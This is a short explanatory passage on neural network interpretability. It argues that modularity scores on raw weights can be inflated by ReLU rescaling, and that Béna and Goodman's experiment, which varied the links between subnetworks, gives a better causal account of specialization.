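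Communities in the weights are made of real connections, but they can fail the counterfactual test. Rescaling a ReLU network's weights can greatly raise its modularity score, Q, without changing any of its outputs, so a high Q on raw weights can't explain the network's behaviour.

Béna and Goodman's experiment passes the test much more convincingly. Their two subnetworks specialize in different digits, and a good explanation is that so few links connect them. The researchers varied the number of links themselves, so this is more than a correlation. The explanation is also useful, since someone designing such a network could use it to decide how many links to allow.

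An explanation of why a network has a division of labour would be equally true whether a subnetwork recognized digits by their loops, by their strokes or by some method nobody has thought of. These methods would lead to different mistakes, so an interpreter would still have to find out what the subnetwork computes to predict which badly written 4s the network will read as 9s.
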